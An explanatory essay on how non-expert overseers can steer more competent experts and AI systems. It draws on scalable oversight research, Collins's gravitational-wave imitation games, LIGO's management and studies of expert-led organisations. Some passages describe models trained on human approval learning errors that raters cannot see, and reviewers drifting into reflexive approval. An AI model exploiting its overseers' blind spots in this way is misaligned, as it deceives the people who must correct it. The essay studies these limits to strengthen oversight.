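# Can overseers steer systems whose competence they lack, and how far does it go?

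## The problem of directing someone who knows more

A business owner who needs a contract hires a lawyer, who knows contract law but has to find out what the owner wants. The owner has a rough idea of what the deal should achieve and knows little about the law, but is still in charge. The owner states the aim, picks the lawyer, reads the draft, asks about anything that looks odd, and decides whether to sign. Product designers have much the same relationship with software engineers, as do hospital boards with their surgeons.

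In each of these pairs one party is an overseer, meaning a person, body or model that directs or judges work it could not do itself. The competence gap is the difference between what the overseer and the overseen can do in the task. Managers and governments have long faced the question of how far an overseer can steer despite that gap. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems outperform people in fields such as competition mathematics and coding, and the people whose feedback shapes those systems often cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask, "How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones?" Alignment here means the effort to make AI systems act consistently with human values.

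Steering means changing what the expert does in the direction the overseer intended. Suppose the owner wants to be able to leave the deal after a year and tells the lawyer so. The owner has steered the work if the lawyer then writes a clause that does let the owner leave, and would not have written it otherwise. It helps to understand why the clause is worded as it is, but the owner can get the right clause without knowing. Understanding is also not enough for steering, since a client may follow every word of a draft and still fail to change any of it.

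Approving an expert's work is also not enough to steer it. An owner who would have signed any draft has approved the contract without influencing it. The expert's obedience is not enough either. A lawyer can copy the owner's sentence about leaving after a year into the draft while a penalty clause nine pages later makes leaving ruinous. One way to test for steering is to ask whether the expert would have produced something different if the overseer had wanted something different, and whether the result would have been what the overseer wanted.

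### Doing the work and talking about it

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise that an overseer might have or lack. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is the ability to talk and judge competently about a field without being able to do its work. A social scientist studying physicists, for example, starts by asking naive questions. After long contact the questions become pertinent, and eventually the researcher can answer questions about physics much as a physicist would, but still can't run an experiment.

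Both abilities depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and can't be fully written down. For interactional expertise, that practice is conversation, and books alone can't replace it. An owner may acquire this expertise by arguing with lawyers for twenty years, but not by reading a handbook on contracts. Philosophers who locate skill in the trained body would doubt that conversation can teach so much. But if Collins and Evans are right, overseers can get better at judging work they can't do at all, which leaves them better placed than the size of the gap suggests. Peer review in science seems to need something like this, since reviewers often come from a neighbouring specialism.

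AI researchers use two terms here. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes these methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the second term, for the effect in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels (the answers or ratings from which it learns) performs better than that supervisor. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists the two as separate research problems. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor's signal, while researchers working on weak-to-strong generalization accept a poor signal and study how far the stronger model can go beyond it.

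### Four claims about supervision across the gap

The hope that a weaker overseer can steer a stronger system comes down to four claims.

One view is that a weak signal can draw out what a strong system already knows. A language model learns from an enormous body of text before anyone trains it for a particular job, so it may already know most of what good medical advice requires and still give the mediocre advice that is common in that text. On this view, a supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the model's abilities the supervisor wants, much as a business owner can point a lawyer at a problem without teaching any law. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's best score that is closed by training on the weak supervisor's labels. But a model can also learn its supervisor's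 mistakes, because training on somebody's judgements rewards predicting those judgements, including the wrong ones.

People usually assume, rather than argue, that judging work is easier than doing it. This is clearly true of some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but a computer can multiply them together in an instant to check the answer. A householder who could not repair a tap can see that it still drips. But UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how it will run. The contract falls between these cases, because the owner can check the names and the price but not whether a court would uphold the penalty clause. How well an overseer can judge work depends largely on whether the quality they care about is visible in the finished product to someone without the expert's training.

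Experts set against each other may expose each other's errors. The owner can pay a second lawyer to look for flaws in the first lawyer's draft, and then only has to recognise a flaw that someone else has found. In the AI version, one copy of a strong model attacks another copy's argument, and a person decides which is correct. UK AISI treats it as an open question whether people can do this. The method can also fail if both copies have the same blind spots, because the critic will then miss the other's mistakes. Similarly, ten favourable reports that share an error are little better evidence than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which examines plans to hand alignment research to AI systems, argues that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

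The remaining claim is that helpers can enable overseers to judge work beyond their own competence. A helper may be a person with interactional expertise who translates between the owner and the lawyer, an AI system that assists a human rater, or a whole organisation of helpers. Someone choosing a place to live among hundreds of cities could never examine every neighbourhood for safety, price and walkability. With enough assistants, one could check each feature of each neighbourhood, others could combine the reports, and the buyer could choose from a short list without anyone having studied every neighbourhood. This works if the question can be divided into parts small enough to judge. Choosing a home can be divided this way, but it is less clear whether physics can, and Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that such techniques would let average online crowd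 workers evaluate new research in string theory. The overseer must also judge when to believe the helpers.

Using rival or helper systems assumes that judging is easier than doing. Both methods replace a judgement the overseer cannot make with a smaller one that the overseer supposedly can, so neither helps if the smaller judgement is also too hard. The claim about weak signals instead allows for bad judgement, provided the strong system does not learn the overseer's errors.

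### Why studies of managers and regulators count as evidence

People have directed experts for centuries, with money and lives at stake and usually no known right answer to check against. Experiments on AI supervision, by contrast, normally need a task whose answer someone already knows, so that the experimenter can score the result. A study that follows managers, regulators and go-betweens over years can record what they do when nobody present can settle who is right, and how they eventually find out that they were wrong.

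In economics, delegation involves a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and may have other aims or better information. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this framework to AI and concludes that alignment is a governance question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Conversely, UK AISI suggests that representative democracy is a special case of a weaker party aligning a stronger one.

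There is also a more direct reason to study how non-experts judge experts. People rate a model's answers during training, and the ratings shape the model. Irving and Askell argued in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that training AI to do what people want therefore requires studying people. Such findings concern the raters themselves, so no analogy is needed for that part of the system.

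It is debatable how encouraging the human record is. *Supervising unreliable experts*, by the blogger yondonfu, credits a good part of the world economy's success to methods that let supervisors direct people who know more than they do: reporting hierarchies, peer review, red teaming (in which colleagues attack a plan to find its weaknesses) and retrospectives. The essay adds that a supervisor who sits through enough peer reviews learns what a good question sounds like, so these methods slowly narrow the gap in knowledge. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements, and economic success shows only that the methods work well enough for the gaps between one person and another. Those gaps may still make the results worse. A business owner who was also an expert in contracts would probably end up with a better contract than an owner working with a lawyer.

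### What people have that AI systems lack

The main doubt about applying lessons from people to machines comes from *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It observes that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, and that they operate without "the social norms and institutional structures that make delegation to human agents tolerably safe". The lawyer in the opening example could lose a licence or a reputation among other lawyers, and a court may one day read the contract. The owner benefits from all of these safeguards without having to do anything. So when a non-expert appears to steer an expert successfully, some of the success may be due to such safeguards rather than to the non-expert.

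In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis contrasts employees with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Employers recruit, train and socialise their staff and gradually give them more responsibility, while the staff pick up institutional knowledge. An AI agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one, and its results can be convincing but subtly wrong. Spinellis therefore recommends tighter technical controls, such as access restrictions, spending limits, audit trails and actions that are easy to reverse.

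The doubt is serious, but the human studies are still relevant. For each one, we need to ask how much the overseer achieved and how much the surrounding institution did. Some institutional supports could perhaps be rebuilt for machines, as Spinellis's audit trails suggest. Overseers of machines also have a few advantages. For example, they can copy a model and have the copy criticize the original's draft, which a client cannot do with a lawyer.

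### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Voudouris and colleagues argue that the central task is to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to monitor and exceed unaided human expertise. They name five bottlenecks.

Human judgement is biased and sensitive to context. In the workshop proposal on cognitive science, Voudouris and colleagues list some distortions that psychologists have documented. An irrelevant third option can shift a preference between two others, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they find something good enough. All of these can affect a rater comparing two answers from a model, and the rater's preference is then used in training as if it were a fact about which answer is better.

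Values differ between individuals and cultures and change over time, so even a perfectly consistent rater reflects only one person's values. This limits every overseer, expert or not. For example, two owners of the same business may want different contracts, and legal knowledge isn't enough to settle which contract to choose.

Overseers have limited attention and can review only so much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that a person supervising an AI agent has to keep track of its written reasoning, plans, choice of tools, exchanges with other software and outputs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what happens when this is more than a reviewer can handle. Reviewers trust automated output too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests for approval lead them to approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose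 the skill to review. This decline can be well advanced before a failure gets past them, so a lack of failures is weak evidence that they are still checking the work.

Overseers are also limited in their counterfactual reasoning, because judging an action means comparing it with the alternatives, and they see only the chosen action play out. If a contract never reaches court, for example, the owner cannot know whether it would have held or whether a different draft would have served better.

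The fifth bottleneck, expertise-limited verification, is the competence gap as it appears during checking. The overseer looks at an error and does not recognise it. An overseer who is short of attention could find the error by looking longer, but one who lacks expertise benefits from more time only by using it to learn the field. The business owner could study the relevant law for a year and then read the draft properly, but few owners can do that, and the next contract may involve a different branch of law.

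An overseer who knows less than the system has to rely on what they can see. People who lack expertise can still judge experts to some degree by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and UK AISI asks whether AI models give off comparable signals. Relying on surface features is especially dangerous in training. If approval is the reward, the model gets better at whatever earns approval, and raters don't penalize errors they can't see. Training can therefore produce errors that pass every check the overseer is shown. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise, so direct training on human feedback will not suffice for them.

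Bringing in experts helps less than one might expect, because a hard task can span several fields and each expert masters only one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes building supervision from many partial judgements, each from a specialist who can rule out an answer but cannot identify the right one. For example, a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it is not a heart condition. That judgement is sound, but with ten candidate diagnoses it rules out only one.

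An overseer who cannot verify a piece of work can also evaluate the process that produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Aviation authorities, for example, certify an aircraft partly by assessing the engineers who built it. For an AI system, the process includes the model and the training that created it, and researchers can study both by examining the model's behaviour and internal workings.

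## Measuring the gap and deciding how much of it to close

An overseer who cannot do a piece of work may still be able to tell when it has been done well. But people are bad at knowing whether they have this ability. Collins and Evans point out in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that a clear account of a science leaves readers feeling that they understand it when they do not. An overseer who has just read a clear briefing therefore cannot easily judge how much they learned from it. Harry Collins avoided this problem by having other people test what he knew.

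### A sociologist among physicists

Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, Collins went to almost every conference and workshop held by the physicists who look for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that events such as colliding black holes send out. That gave him interactional expertise in their field, though he could not do the physics himself.

For the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins, and tried to identify it. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. Collins calls this an imitation game, after the parlour game from which Alan Turing developed his test of machine intelligence.

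Collins and Evans explain that the rules helped Collins, because the organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised the player's doctorate) and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The game therefore tested whether Collins could explain the physics in words. It was also tiny. It compared one sociologist with one physicist on seven questions, so Collins would have looked better than he was if that physicist happened to write weak answers.

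*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a second test, which is more useful for overseers because it also measured how well people of different backgrounds could judge the answers. In 2015 a physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. One asked whether physicists could separate two overlapping signals that arrived a second apart, and another asked why a future detector should be underground. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers then read all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 (the writer does not know the physics) to 4 (the writer knows it), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

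| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 better-informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 better-informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gap between the first and third rows shows how well each group of markers could tell specialists from articulate outsiders. Expert markers gave the specialists 27 points and the social scientists 17, a lead of 10. Among the social scientists who did the marking, the better-informed ones gave the specialists a lead of 7, and the other two gave both groups 19. Those two put everybody between 17 and 20, near the middle of the scale. Collins concludes that the public are easy to fool because all experts look the same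 to them, but two people are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

The social scientists who knew his work were better at judging answers than at writing them. Those who wrote answers scored only 17 with the expert markers, yet those who acted as markers recovered seven of the ten points that separated them from the specialists. This fits the common assumption that judging is easier than doing. General scientific training helped less than one might expect. The other physicists' answers earned 19 points, only two more than the social scientists', although the best of these physicists had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers about them for review committees.

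Each of these averages comes from one to four markers, so one person can shift it a lot. Collins later asked two more physicists, from a university where few people worked on gravitational waves, to mark the same answers. One gave the specialists a 7-point lead over the social scientists and the other gave them no lead, so an overseer who hired one physicist to judge this work could have got either result.

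A review in Physics World objected that Collins and Evans's wider theory of expertise generalises from a single case study, though a thorough one. Collins and Evans have since run imitation games on other subjects. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports that blind people passed as sighted in 86% of cases, while sighted people passed as blind in 13%. This is what one would expect if interactional expertise comes from conversation, because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. But passing as sighted is very different from judging a technical proposal, and the evidence on that ability still comes mostly from Collins himself.

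### What ten years of conversation can buy

An argument from 2000 shows what this kind of knowledge lets an overseer do. Barry Barish was then director of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), whose laser beams travel along arms four kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist, Bob Spero, thought the project should have used its 40-metre prototype to do more research on noise, the unwanted disturbances that hide a signal. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

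Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced the noise to about the level LIGO required, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the remaining sensitivity. Most people who could follow this argument would have accepted it, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up more light inside the instrument. It had not, and the full-size machines would need it. Collins asked whether adding it could introduce new kinds of noise. "Of course," said Barish, who expected hard and boring engineering work but no fundamental obstacle.

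Each side turned out to be partly right. LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, told the Caltech Archives, in *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), that all three detectors would reach their design sensitivity by the end of 2001. They reached it in 2005, after years of work on the kind of noise Barish had called boring. No fundamental source of noise stopped them.

Collins found the weak point in an expert's argument but could not say how much it mattered. A good question can still steer a project by making the experts look into something they had passed over. But Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue in *Expertise revisited II* that people with only interactional expertise should often not hold the power that professional scientists hold. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he disagreed with the physicists about them and came to regard the attempt as futile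 and perhaps misguided.

### How the knowledge goes out of date

By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and his answers on the second test showed some of the effects. The question about underground detectors concerned gravity gradients, small changes in gravitational pull that disturb the detector's mirrors. Collins wrote that wind caused most of them by changing the density of the air, so even a shallow tunnel would help. That was the accepted view around 2000, but physicists had since found that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which a detector can avoid only if it is much deeper.

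When Collins marked the physicists' answers to this question, he thought they were all wrong and he was right, and he discovered his mistake only after many inquiries. Out-of-date knowledge is hard to notice because it feels like having caught the experts in an error. Collins gave his own answers 28 points and the physicists' 23, while the physicists who marked the test gave him 25 and their colleagues 27. He estimates that with more current knowledge he would have given the physicists two more points.

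An overseer who once knew a field well may be more likely to misjudge work in it than a newcomer, who at least expects to be confused. A former programmer who now runs a company could reject a sound design because it breaks a rule that programmers have since abandoned. The risk is greater with AI systems because developers replace them so often. Someone who spends six months learning where one model tends to go wrong may find that its successor makes different mistakes.

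### Knowing whom the field ignores

Collins thinks he could recover most of the technical knowledge he has lost with a few emails or telephone calls. He misses what he calls domain-specific discrimination more. This is the non-technical knowledge that technical experts use to judge one another, such as who is careful and who has a favourite theory to defend.

The standard example concerns Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed to detect gravitational waves decades before anyone else accepted a detection. In 1996 Weber and a colleague published a journal paper linking those earlier signals to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, and Collins writes that to an outsider it looks like a possible Nobel prize. When he asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that nobody else thought it worth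 reading.

Software had the same difficulty as outsiders. The physics preprint server arXiv uses a program to help sort submitted papers. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), the program sets aside the most common words, compares the remaining technical vocabulary with that of each discipline, and flags papers that fit none of them. This caught a good deal of fringe work, because fringe authors often write in a way that no discipline does. But Weber wrote like a physicist, and the 1996 paper passed when Collins and his colleagues ran it through the screening in 2015.

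Funding decisions can depend on this knowledge. In 1992 Weber wrote to members of Congress that, according to a new theory, his own much cheaper detectors were so sensitive that the large laser instruments were a waste of money. The specialists easily dismissed the letter, but a politician could not have found the flaw in it. The only answer Collins sees is for decision-makers to go by the views of mainstream scientific institutions.

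That is reasonable advice, but the overseer who follows it also takes on the field's prejudices. Collins and colleagues report that gravitational-wave scientists judged results partly by a history of failures and experience of working together, but also by the prestige of a university and even nationality. An overseer can infer something about the next result from a record of failures, but almost nothing from nationality. It also takes years to get to know the people in a field. Collins kept 104 emails from the first two days after LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave, in September 2015. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He guesses he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

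*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using a chatbot in place of this knowledge. The researchers spent about ten hours on each of two areas of physics, choosing ten papers from viXra, a repository of "alternative" views written mostly by qualified scientists who can write in the standard style. They loaded these papers into a customised chatbot with instructions on how to use them. The meaning of the chatbot's answers stayed fairly stable over repeated runs, and a new user would have had no way to see which papers it had been given. An overseer who learns a field from a chatbot should therefore find out which sources it draws on and check its account with people who work in that field.

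### What managers carry over from other fields

A manager who runs a series of large projects can't spend ten years with each new group of scientists. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, used interviews with two directors of large scientific projects to ask how such managers cope. These directors make technical decisions about sciences in which they have done no research, and the scientists doing that research have to accept the decisions. Collins and Sanders suggest that directors combine interactional expertise with referred expertise, which is expertise gained in one field and applied to directing work in another. Sanders was writing partly about his own profession, having managed LIGO's construction after a career in particle physics.

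Collins and colleagues later distinguished two things that had gone under this name. The first is technical knowledge from a manager's previous field that proves useful in the new one, though the manager must understand the new field well enough to see where it applies. The second is knowledge of how scientists behave, which requires far less understanding of the new subject. For example, people who champion one approach often insist that rival ideas will fail and that their own is simple and ready to use, and a manager who has heard this in one laboratory will know when to discount it in another.

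Barish gives an example of the technical kind in CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020). When he took over LIGO in 1994, the project planned to use a gas laser whose green light the physicists could see as they lined up their mirrors. Barish thought that solid-state lasers had a better future, but their infrared light was invisible. This did not bother him, because he came from particle physics, where researchers never see their beams. He then brought in three of the leading laser groups, from Germany, Australia and the United States. They formed the core of LIGO's laser team, and he left the design of the laser to them.

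Ordinary project management carried over less well. Barish says he could pass an exam in the subject, but that its methods suit something like a bridge, which engineers design once and then build under a clear chain of command. Physicists often find that an experiment doesn't do what they wanted, or think of something better halfway through, and then they need a looser organisation. Barish had to work out how to give LIGO enough discipline to keep to its schedule and enough freedom to change its plans. His previous project, a detector for a giant particle collider that Congress cancelled in 1993, had taught him about politics but didn't help with LIGO's technology.

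New managers who lose the old staff lose the people best able to tell them that they are wrong. Sanders told the Caltech Archives that LIGO was in most ways easier to build than the collider's detector had been, but he found managing the people harder than building the machine. About twenty of the original thirty or forty members of the group left, and he admitted that he never quite understood how to run the project successfully while making them feel productive. In his account nobody asked them to go, but Barish recalled in 2020 that one of his first tasks had been to move out people who would not contribute constructively. Spero, whose doubts about noise Collins later put to Barish, was among those who left.

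LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves, and Barish shared a Nobel prize for it. These accounts therefore come from managers who succeeded, and managers who carried the wrong lessons into a new field are interviewed less often. The career of Barish's predecessor, Robbie Vogt, helps correct for this. Sanders recalls that Los Alamos prized Vogt's advice as a member of its oversight committee, while LIGO's engineers complained that they could not get decisions out of him, though Sanders grants that Vogt was under attack at the time. Judging a project well from a committee evidently takes different abilities from running one.

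### Whether expert bosses do better

If referred expertise and good advisers were enough, we might expect organisations led by outsiders to do about as well as those led by people trained in the work. The economist Amanda Goodall has compared the two in several kinds of organisation.

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined whether the chief executives of top US hospitals had trained as doctors. It covered the 100 highest-scoring hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery) in a 2009 *US News and World Report* ranking. Doctors ran 235 of about 6,500 US hospitals, under 4%, but 51 of the top 100 in cancer, 34 in digestive disorders and 37 in heart care. They were also more common towards the top of the lists. In cancer, they led 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50.

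On the ranking's 100-point quality scale, hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher than those led by other managers, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Cancer hospitals averaged 31.6 under doctors and 23.6 under other managers, but whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only 9% of the variation in the cancer scores. The scores of doctor-led cancer hospitals also varied about four times as much as the others, which suggests that a few outstanding hospitals pull up the average. Goodall found the same pattern when she used rank order instead of scores, and when she kept only hospitals that appeared in just one of the three lists.

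These cross-sectional data compare hospitals at a single moment, so they can't show whether a hospital's quality came before or after a doctor took charge. A famous hospital may attract doctors who want to run it, or its board may prefer to appoint doctors. The ranking also draws partly on a survey of physicians' opinions, so a hospital may rank higher because of the same prestige that attracts doctor-managers. Goodall says the study does not prove that doctors lead better, and calls for research that follows hospitals over time.

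Her work on universities goes some way towards that. An early cross-sectional study found that, among the world's top 100 universities, higher-ranked ones tended to have more highly cited presidents. In *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009), Goodall followed British universities over time and found that research quality tended to improve after a university appointed a more accomplished scholar to lead it. That order is consistent with the leader causing the improvement, but a university that has already decided to put research first may both hire a distinguished scholar and improve for other reasons.

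Performance is easier to measure in basketball, because everyone agrees on who won. In *Why do leaders matter?* (2011), Goodall, Kahn and Oswald compared coaches in the NBA, the US professional league, and found that former star players made the best ones. Teams whose coach had a long NBA playing career finished about six places higher, in a league of 29, than teams whose coach had never played in it. The study allowed for differences in what teams spent on players. But nobody assigned coaches to teams at random, so promising teams may have found it easier to hire former stars.

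The results agree across all three settings, so coincidence is unlikely, though a similar bias could affect all of them. They also don't show how much expertise a boss needs. Goodall counted anyone with a medical degree as a physician and had no consistent record of how long each had practised. A psychiatrist running a heart hospital would count as an expert leader despite being unable to operate on a heart. The hospital study may therefore be better evidence about referred and interactional expertise than about the ability to do the work being judged.

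It is also unclear which benefits of an expert boss would carry over to AI. Goodall suggests that doctors who run hospitals understand the core work intuitively, and that their credibility helps them attract good staff. Next Big Idea Club's *Credible*, a summary of her later book, adds that bosses who understand a job set suitable goals and give informed feedback. An AI model has no career and doesn't choose where to work, so the help with recruitment wouldn't carry over. Better goals and feedback would still matter to an overseer of AI, but Goodall's data don't show how much of the advantage comes from them.

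### Management practices that travel

The best evidence on the other side comes from weaving firms near Mumbai. Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), sent consultants to 20 plants belonging to 17 firms. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At 14 randomly chosen plants, they stayed another four months to help introduce 38 standard manufacturing practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they break down and tracking stock. The other six plants received only the diagnosis.

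Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full treatment, compared with the others. The number of plants was small, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than Goodall's comparisons. About nine years later, some of the same researchers found that the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the comparison plants. Turnover among managers was a common reason, so even practices that anyone can write down seem to depend on particular people.

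The two sets of findings can be reconciled. The Indian trial changed the firms' practices but kept their owners, who had been in the weaving business for years, so the consultants were adding general methods to the firms' existing knowledge. Goodall compared organisations that had different leaders, and could not hold their practices constant. Record-keeping may well help almost any organisation, and among organisations with good records, those with an expert in charge may do better still.

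General methods may work best on faults that anyone can see once somebody counts them. A manager who knows nothing about looms can find out how many stood idle last week, but a hospital's chief executive can't use a count like that to judge which of two surgeons has the better plan for a new department. Basketball does not fit this neatly, because the whole crowd can see the score and expert coaches still seem to do better. Perhaps an outsider can use measurements to discover that something is wrong, but needs knowledge of the work to decide what to change. Researchers could test this by introducing the same practices in doctor-led and manager-led hospitals. If the idea is right, the two groups should become more alike in things like waiting times than in decisions such as which treatments to offer.

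An overseer has to decide how much to learn. Keeping records of defects, costs and delays requires little knowledge of the field and is nearly always worth doing. Learning enough to question a proposal takes much longer, and is worthwhile for someone who will make many decisions in the same field. Barish, for example, learned enough about lasers to doubt the plan he had inherited and to know whom to call. Learning to do the work is seldom worth it for oversight alone. The owner of a small firm who uses an AI system to write software might keep a log of every failure from the first day, and learn about software design only if the firm keeps having to choose between designs.

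### A self-test for overseers

Overseers can adapt Collins's second game to test themselves before they rely on their own judgement. The test requires help from a few specialists and takes far less time than attending conferences for a decade.

1. **Choose the questions.** The overseer lists the decisions they expect to make, and a specialist writes questions on which those decisions would turn. Eight questions are too few, because one lucky or careless mark can change the result. Twenty or thirty would be better.

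2. **Collect answers of known quality.** Practitioners answer some of the questions, and articulate people from outside the field answer the same ones. To prepare for overseeing AI, the specialist can add answers from stronger and weaker models, and sound answers into which someone has put a serious mistake. An editor makes them all similar in length and style, since otherwise the overseer may simply reward good prose.

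3. **Judge without help.** The overseer reads the answers in pairs, one good and one poor, in random order. For each pair they pick the better answer, say how sure they are and write down a reason. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs will get 15 or more right only about one time in fifty, so 15 is a sensible pass mark, and the overseer should fix it before starting. Each pair should come from different authors, or else the overseer may just learn to recognise one person's habits.

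4. **Compare with the specialists.** Specialists score the same answers separately, and so does the overseer. Dividing the lead that the overseer gives to good answers by the lead that specialists give them shows how much of the difference the overseer can see. In Collins's table the better-informed social scientists would get 7 divided by 10, or 0.7, and the others would get zero. Collins himself would get 1.2, which doesn't make him a better judge than the physicists, since he had marked some of them down for being more up to date than he was.

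5. **Look into the disagreements.** The overseer asks a specialist about every good answer they scored low, starting with those they felt surest about. This is how Collins found out about gravity gradients, and an overall score would have hidden it.

6. **Try to continue an argument.** A specialist picks a real dispute and stops the record at a point where one side seems to have won. The overseer writes down what they would ask next, and then compares it with what a well-informed critic asked. Collins set his readers this exercise at the point where Barish seemed to have settled the argument about noise.

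7. **Test knowledge of the people.** The overseer looks through a handful of respectable-looking papers, some of which the field ignores, and tries to say which ones. Most outsiders will fail. That result is useful too, because it tells them to ask insiders about any surprising paper before acting on it.

The results will probably be uneven. An overseer might do well on questions about cost and reliability but no better than chance on questions about design. They can then trust their own judgement on cost and reliability and get advice on design. They should repeat the test whenever the field changes or a new model replaces the old one, using new questions each time, because questions whose answers they have already seen mostly test memory.

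An overseer who knows nobody in the field must first find specialists qualified to set the test, and may choose badly. If the AI system outperforms every specialist, the test can include only problems whose answers someone can check, such as whether a program runs correctly. An overseer who passes such a test still does not know how well they would judge a research plan whose results will take ten years.

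## Setting the goal and leaving the method to the expert

An overseer who knows what they can judge still has to tell the expert what to do. The owner who wants to be able to leave a deal after a year can give the expert that goal. The owner could add an acceptance condition, which states what will count as done, such as that leaving must cost no more than one month's fees. The owner could also prescribe a method, such as reusing the termination clause from last year's contract.

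The owner needs little knowledge of law to set the goals, because they come from the business, although the owner may want something that no contract can give. Prescribing a method takes the lawyer's own knowledge, and an owner who does it badly can spoil good work, for example by insisting on a clause from last year that may not hold up under this year's law. Acceptance conditions fall in between. Anyone can set a limit on the cost of leaving the contract, but the owner needs some knowledge of how contracts go wrong to rule out a clause that lets the other side keep the customer list.

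Overseers who leave the method to experts still have to decide how much detail to settle first, because an overseer's method can be an expert's goal. For Barish, LIGO's solid-state laser was a method for detecting gravitational waves, but for the laser groups he brought in, it was the goal.

### Who decides what when people code with AI

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide these decisions with an AI system. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. One of Anthropic's Claude models read each transcript, listed the main decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and noted whether the user or Claude had made it.

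On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning included the goal, the general approach and what counts as done, while execution covered smaller choices, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, but the categories are too broad to show quite that. A user who dictated the approach but never said what would count as done could get the same score as a user who did the reverse.

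The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, regardless of their job, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the unusual case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

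Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model rated the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. It counted a session as having hit trouble if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The rates below come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

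| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the problem seems to bring most of the benefit. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, and the gap was only one percentage point for partial success. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, which may mean that referred expertise helps in directing an agent. But Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell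 Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

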